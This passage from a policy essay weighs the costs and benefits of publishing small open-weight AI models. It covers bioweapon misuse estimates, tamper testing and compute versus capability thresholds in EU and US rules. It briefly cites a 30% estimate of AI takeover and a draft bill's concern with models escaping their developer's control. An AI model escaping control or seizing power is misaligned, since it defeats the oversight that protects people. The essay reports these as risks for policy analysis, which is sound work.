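None of these measures appears in the documentation for four of the ten models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's own GLM-4.5. Developers may have taken precautions without writing about them, and some published other safety tests. Still, Z.ai's delay a year later was a change from common practice.

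More elaborate kinds of staged access work poorly for small models. A developer can publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server, but the user then needs an internet connection and loses the privacy that made a local model attractive. If the hidden part is small, an attacker can often reconstruct it. A developer can also publish an encrypted model that works only with the developer's cooperation, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters. For a 30-billion-parameter model, it is more practical to offer access through an ordinary interface for a few weeks and then release the model in full.

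### Unsolved problems for small and medium models

The same paper lists 16 open technical problems, and several are especially important for models that people can run at home.

One open question is how to test a model for all the changes users may make to it. Most research on tampering looks at fine-tuning. People who run small models also compress them, remove parts and merge several models into one, and researchers know much less about how these changes affect safeguards. Small models are at least cheap to test. A developer that can afford to train one can usually afford to fine-tune a copy to be harmful and test what it can do.

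Another open question is how well a filtered model performs when it has a search engine. Human experts search their own subjects better than beginners do, so a model that knows no virology may be worse at finding the right papers. To the authors' knowledge, nobody has directly tested this on realistic tasks with large models. Such a test would show how well filtering protects against someone who connects a small model to the internet, which is easy to do.

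Hosting sites also can't keep track of modified models, because testing so many for tampering would cost too much. Researchers can compare two sets of weights to see whether one came from the other, but tracing all the models on a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but it may become undetectable when someone compresses, fine-tunes or merges the model. Many of the uncensored models that 10a Labs counted were compressed copies, so such marks would often fail on the models investigators most need to trace.

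Finally, private companies have little reason to pay for this work. A developer that filters its training data pays for the filtering and may lose some customers in biology, but an attacker can still download a rival's unfiltered model of the same size.

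## Weighing benefits against costs, and where rules draw the line

A government could make every developer filter and test its models, so that careful developers no longer lost customers to careless ones. That would be worth the expense for only some models. Deciding which ones requires comparing the likelihood and severity of the harm a release might do with what people would lose if the developer kept the weights private. Ryan Greenblatt attempted this comparison in 2025 for open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons.

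### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt guesses that there would be about 100,000 more expected deaths a year if developers published the weights of models above the threshold than if they offered equally capable models only through interfaces with good safeguards against this kind of misuse.

Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which he takes to have killed about 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give

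0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year.

With pandemics of that size, reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points. Even worse pandemics may explain part of the difference, since Greenblatt expects a few extreme events to account for much of the average.

Experience would be a poor check on this estimate. If the extra chance is 0.33% a year, there is a 97% chance of no extra pandemic in ten years. An average of 100,000 deaths a year means many years with few or no deaths and a rare year with tens of millions.

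He uses a range of $1 million to $10 million a life to allow for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. This gives an annual cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

He believed that specialists would estimate a similar number of deaths, but the number depends heavily on how many people would attempt an attack with at least slight competence. One commenter pointed out that the security writer Bruce Schneier had run contests for cheap and devastating terrorist plots, yet terrorists hardly ever attempt such plots. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of attackers reduces the risk a lot, but he thought a few competent attempts were enough to justify probabilities this low. He also worried that one publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have in the United States. Another commenter thought 0.1% was too low.

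His estimate also depends on his assumption about closed models. In 2025, most novices in the largest computer-based study had little trouble getting sensitive biological information from closed models. If attackers could already get half of the dangerous help from closed models, publishing the weights would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 100,000.

### What he sets against the deaths

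Greenblatt still thinks the benefits of releasing these models probably outweigh the costs, because he expects far more deaths from AI systems that escape human control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of all people on average, through takeovers and in other ways. Open weights help outside safety researchers, and they also show the public what AI can do, which he thinks would help people prepare.

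He didn't calculate how large these benefits would have to be, but it can be estimated from his figures. An average death toll of 20% of about 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Each year of access to open weights would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced that total by one part in 16,000.

That sounds easy to achieve, but nobody could measure an effect so small, and open weights might raise the risk instead. Greenblatt himself notes that they could help outside researchers make AI more capable, which he thinks would probably be bad. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely, but that doesn't mean open release makes it less likely. The argument also depends on a very high estimate of the danger. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.02% of people on average, open weights would have to cut that risk by about 6% for every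 year of access, which is much harder to believe.

Greenblatt would consider it aggressive for a company to make such a release on its own authority. If he expected governments and companies to handle later risks well, he would probably no longer think the deaths were worth it. He also expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%.

### Bringing a model forward by three months

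Greenblatt compares a world that has such open models with one that has none. A single developer's decision usually makes less difference, because someone else may soon publish a comparable model. If a rival would do so in three months regardless, releasing now adds only a quarter of the annual benefit and a quarter of the annual harm, or about 25,000 expected deaths.

The developer also won't know whether its model is above the threshold. Allowing for that,

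extra deaths = chance the model is above the threshold × 100,000 × months brought forward ÷ 12

The illustrative table below assumes that people gain $5 billion a year, or $1.25 billion over three months, from having the model's weights instead of paying for access to a closed version. The $5 billion figure is invented, since no good estimate exists.

| Chance the model is above the threshold | Extra deaths in three months | Cost at $1 million to $10 million a life | Better choice if the gain is $1.25 billion |
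|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 | $25 million to $250 million | Release |
| 1 in 100 | 250 | $250 million to $2.5 billion | Release only if a life is valued below $5 million |
| 1 in 10 | 2,500 | $2.5 billion to $25 billion | Withhold |
| Certain | 25,000 | $25 billion to $250 billion | Withhold |

If a life is valued at $10 million, the costs outweigh the benefits once the chance passes 1 in 200. At $1 million a life, the threshold is 1 in 20. A more useful model could justify a higher chance, and a gain of $50 billion a year would make both thresholds ten times as high. Greenblatt would also add something for safety research, which could change the result in any row.

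A developer can't justify a harmful release by saying that a rival would have done the same three months later. A shorter gap between the two releases reduces the harms and benefits of the first by the same fraction, so it doesn't change which choice is better. If four developers in a row each bring the danger forward by three months, together they cause the full 100,000 expected deaths.

The calculation assumes that a model below the threshold gives an attacker no help, but a model just below it would still help a little. It also assumes that the release doesn't speed up the rival. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, the release adds almost no deaths, but it also brings smaller benefits.

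### Models near the threshold and models well below it

Two models with 30 billion parameters can belong in different rows of that table, even though both fit on the same gaming graphics card. One might be a general chatbot whose developer removed virology from its training data and found that even a retrained copy did badly on biology tests. The other might be a model trained to help virologists. It makes sense to publish the chatbot quickly and to be very careful with the virology model.

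The hard cases are models that some experts place near the threshold and others place well below it. In 2025 Greenblatt guessed there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, with its abilities fully drawn out, exceeded the thresholds companies had set. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its own "High" level, and released gpt-oss-120b after a specially trained copy came close to o3 on several biology tests. Someone who gave that copy a 35% chance of exceeding the thresholds would expect 8,750 deaths from making it available three months earlier, while someone who gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance would expect 25. Disagreement about the chance can therefore matter much more than disagreement about the value of a life.

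By this reasoning, some small models are no longer clearly below the threshold. Greenblatt also doubted that anyone could confidently rule out dangerous help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best small open models now roughly match it on general tests. It is reasonable to put their chance well below 35%, because they store fewer obscure facts and because novices in the laboratory trial gained little from the leading models of 2025. But these reasons don't obviously bring it down to 1 in 1,000.

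Whether it is worth delaying a release to test a model depends on how likely the model is to be above the threshold. On the same figures, a month's delay would cost about $420 million ($5 billion ÷ 12). Suppose testing catches half of the models above the threshold and raises no false alarms. If a model has a 1 in 10 chance of being above it, testing would prevent an expected $1.25 billion to $12.5 billion of harm, so the delay is clearly worthwhile. At 1 in 1,000, testing would prevent only $12.5 million to $125 million of harm, much less than the delay costs.

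Tests that don't delay the release are much better value. At 1 in 1,000, even a $1 million test would be worth more to society than it costs, though a small company might struggle to pay for it. A month is a realistic length for a review. According to Clark, in *Import AI 465*, Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis wants leading companies to begin by voluntarily submitting models to a standards body up to 30 days before release.

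### Four ways to draw the line

A regulator can't do this calculation for every model on Hugging Face, so it needs a simpler rule for deciding which ones to examine. The main candidates are parameter count, training compute, distance from the frontier and tested capability. Two difficult cases show how well each criterion works: Muse Glimmer, Meta's distilled general model with about 30 billion parameters, and Evo 2, the DNA model whose main versions have 7 billion and 40 billion parameters.

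| Rule | Muse Glimmer | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, with a limit of 35 billion | Exempt | Smaller version exempt |
| Training compute, with a limit of 10²⁵ operations | Exempt unless it trained on about 60 trillion tokens | Exempt |
| Distance from the frontier | Light checks if it is well behind | No clear answer, because general tests don't measure its abilities |
| Tested capability | Depends on the results | Depends on the results, if the tests suit DNA models |

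A parameter limit is the easiest rule to apply, since anyone can count the parameters in a published file. But it would exempt Muse Glimmer without further checks, even though the model scored well above human experts on a written test of practical pathogen knowledge. Developers could also keep their models just under the limit.

Compute limits have the same problem. By the usual rule of thumb, reaching 10²⁵ operations takes

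10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 28 billion active parameters) ≈ 60 trillion tokens

for a model like Muse Glimmer, about twice as many as Z.ai used to train GLM-5. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters would need more than 550 trillion. Almost any small model is therefore exempt. If the rule counts only the small model's own training, it also leaves out the far larger computation that produced the model it learned from. The 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the same rule of thumb, less than a quarter of the limit.

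A fixed compute limit also gets weaker over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every six to eight months, after two years developers can reach the same ability with an eighth to a sixteenth of the compute. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to catch equally capable models.

Judging a model by its distance from the frontier avoids that problem, because the frontier moves as models improve. It also roughly matches the burden to what a release adds. But a developer has to decide which frontier to use. GLM-5.3 is six or seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index, but on Z.ai's own figures it matched a leading closed model at finding flaws. Evo 2 could be among the best models in its field, so it may not be behind at all. And even a model that stays a year behind the frontier will eventually pass any fixed danger threshold.

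In principle, a rule based on tested capability works best because it is the only one of these rules that measures the danger itself. It can exempt a weak large model and catch a dangerous small one. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives a legal reason to prefer it. Regulators generally care about foreseeable harm and how likely it is, so they can defend a rule about capability more easily than one about how a developer licenses its model.

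Testing is expensive and can miss a dangerous ability. A test designed to measure how much a model helps amateurs would be of little use for Evo 2, which is mainly useful to experts. A developer would also have to test a copy fine-tuned to do harm. Doing all this for every model with a few billion parameters would be wasteful.

A sensible regulator could combine the rules. It could use cheap written tests to identify the general models that need a full examination, and send models of any size trained on virus genomes straight to specialists. It could still use compute to find the companies most likely to produce the next big advance, but a low compute figure shouldn't by itself exempt a model that does well on dangerous subjects.

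### Europe's compute threshold

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly uses training compute to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk." It presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, based on its abilities or reach.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide some of the technical documentation that the Act requires of other developers, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Under the Act's code of practice, as Tse and colleagues describe it, developers of those models have to evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, report serious incidents and protect their systems from intruders, even if the weights are open.

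A small model like Muse Glimmer would normally not face the heavier duties, and its permissive licence should help it qualify for the lighter ones. Kimi K3's custom licence may not count as free and open-source, because it requires some businesses to make a separate agreement. Evo 2 may not even count as a general-purpose model, since it handles only DNA.

The threshold could miss larger models too. GLM-5's main training took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Z.ai later turned that model into GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks. Unless the later training took almost half as much computing as the main training, GLM-5.3 would still be under the threshold, and the Commission would have to designate it individually.

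### American rules and bills

The White House uses capability to decide which models to test, but it has exempted open models. Under the voluntary framework it completed in August 2026, American developers of closed models with state-of-the-art hacking scores submit them to the government before release, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also report the exemption. Officials did not tell anyone outside the process exactly where they drew the line. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

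This exemption is easy to defend for a harmless 3-billion-parameter model, and it spares small developers some paperwork. But it would also cover an American open model that was better at hacking than any other, even though its developer couldn't withdraw it after a bad result, while OpenAI has to consider testing a closed model that it could switch off. A rule based on the risk of release would require at least as much checking of capable open models as of closed ones.

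The policy has moved on since August. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported on 4 December that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They compare three bills in Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect make the administration's current approach law.
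- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators and would set no binding federal safety standards.

Approval before release suits open weights best, because that is the last time a regulator can prevent people from downloading them. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately after it passed, but they would help only if officials noticed the danger before publication. Most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the trend measured at Tsinghua University holds, an ability that today takes a model the size of GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, would by then take about 21 billion. Small models could therefore do what today's large models do by the time a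 bill written for large models came into force.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe it as a set of requirements for frontier AI. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't give a compute threshold or mention open weights. How much the Act would affect small models depends on how the final text defines "frontier".

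An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, shows how such a definition can work. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that any developer that trained a model past a compute limit would have to report incidents and publish certain information, whatever its revenue. Larger companies would have more duties, and only about five would have to hire a licensed evaluator for continuous assessment. An earlier federal draft had used revenue alone, which would have let a rich laboratory with no sales train a frontier model without obligations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that this draft closely followed the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Those states now require transparency, safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

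California's compute limit is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, so small models are even less likely to reach it. The July FRONTIER bill would have let the regulator raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds (Office of Representative Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Raising them would spare developers who pose little risk, but to catch small models that had become dangerous, a regulator would have to lower the compute threshold.

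The July bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, handles one problem well. It doesn't count the risk from information that people can already find in similar form from sources other than AI models. A developer could point to a textbook but couldn't excuse a dangerous release by pointing to last month's open model. That would prevent risk from slowly increasing as each developer compares its model only with the one before.

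Anthropic's draft bill sets its limit by the size of the possible harm. It would let the government block a model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). This rule covers small models as well as large ones. But officials would need to decide how likely the harm must be before they block a model. In the illustration above, even a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being above the threshold poses some risk of killing millions.

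### The November 2026 framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a guide that combines red lines with lighter duties for models further behind the closed frontier. It covers only general-purpose models whose risky abilities are at or near that frontier, which excludes Evo 2 and most small models.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider what the most capable attacker could get out of the weights, who might try, and where people would use the model. Developers then weigh this against society's ability to withstand the damage. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that screens DNA orders and unacceptable in one that doesn't. This approach is reasonable but awkward for open weights, because people in both countries can download them.

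The result puts each model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights, because the risk is acceptable even after people remove the safeguards |
| Yellow | Releases the model in stages, or gives only approved users access |
| Red | Suspends the release |

The guide also recommends testing a model again after any important change to its training, its design or the tools it can use. If someone gave a small model a search engine for biology papers, they might have to repeat tests the model had passed without it.

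The framework's weakness is that developers apply it to their own models. It has no numerical formula for weighing the four considerations, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a careless one could always choose the green zone. Governments could use the same structure, but they would need specific tests and somebody independent to run them.

### Foreign releases and criminals

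National rules work best on companies that a government can fine or shut down. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that most AI policy ideas assume a small number of developers whom officials can influence, and that powerful open models break this assumption.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the country, could use its closed models Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts. Moonshot couldn't have switched off Kimi K3 for everyone after people had downloaded the weights.

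The United States also can't directly require a Chinese company to test a model that it publishes in China. European law applies to foreign developers who offer models in the EU, but it is hard to enforce if the company has no office or income there. China could regulate its own developers. For now, its rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic biological or cyber misuse, according to Stanford scholar Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web.

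A government could instead ban its own residents from using a dangerous foreign model. Law-abiding users would mostly obey, but someone planning a cyberattack is already willing to break a more serious law. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a ban stopped 95% of legitimate use and 10% of criminal use. It would do more good than harm only if the damage from criminals was more than 9.5 times as large as the benefit to everyone else. Most domestic bans would likewise stop a larger share of legitimate use than of criminal use. Licence terms are even weaker because, as Mishcon de Reya notes, they don't bind people who never agreed to them.

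Removing a model from American hosting sites would inconvenience more people, including some attackers. But Chinese sites such as ModelScope also host open models, and anyone with a copy can share it privately, using only a memory stick for a small model under 20 GB.

Mishcon de Reya thinks controls on chips are more realistic than controls on software, because chips are scarce and traceable. Chip controls can slow the training of large foreign models, and so delay the small models that developers distil from them. They do much less once a model can run on a gaming card that millions of people own. The firm concludes that keeping weights closed may gain time, but that institutions will have to become secure enough to cope with attackers who have good AI.

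In biology, governments can also act on the materials an attacker needs. Greenblatt wants much better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which could cut the expected deaths from every open model. If screening halved those deaths, his estimate would fall to 50,000 a year, and the table's flipping points would double to 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order without knowing whether the customer used AI, which model they used, or where its developer is based.
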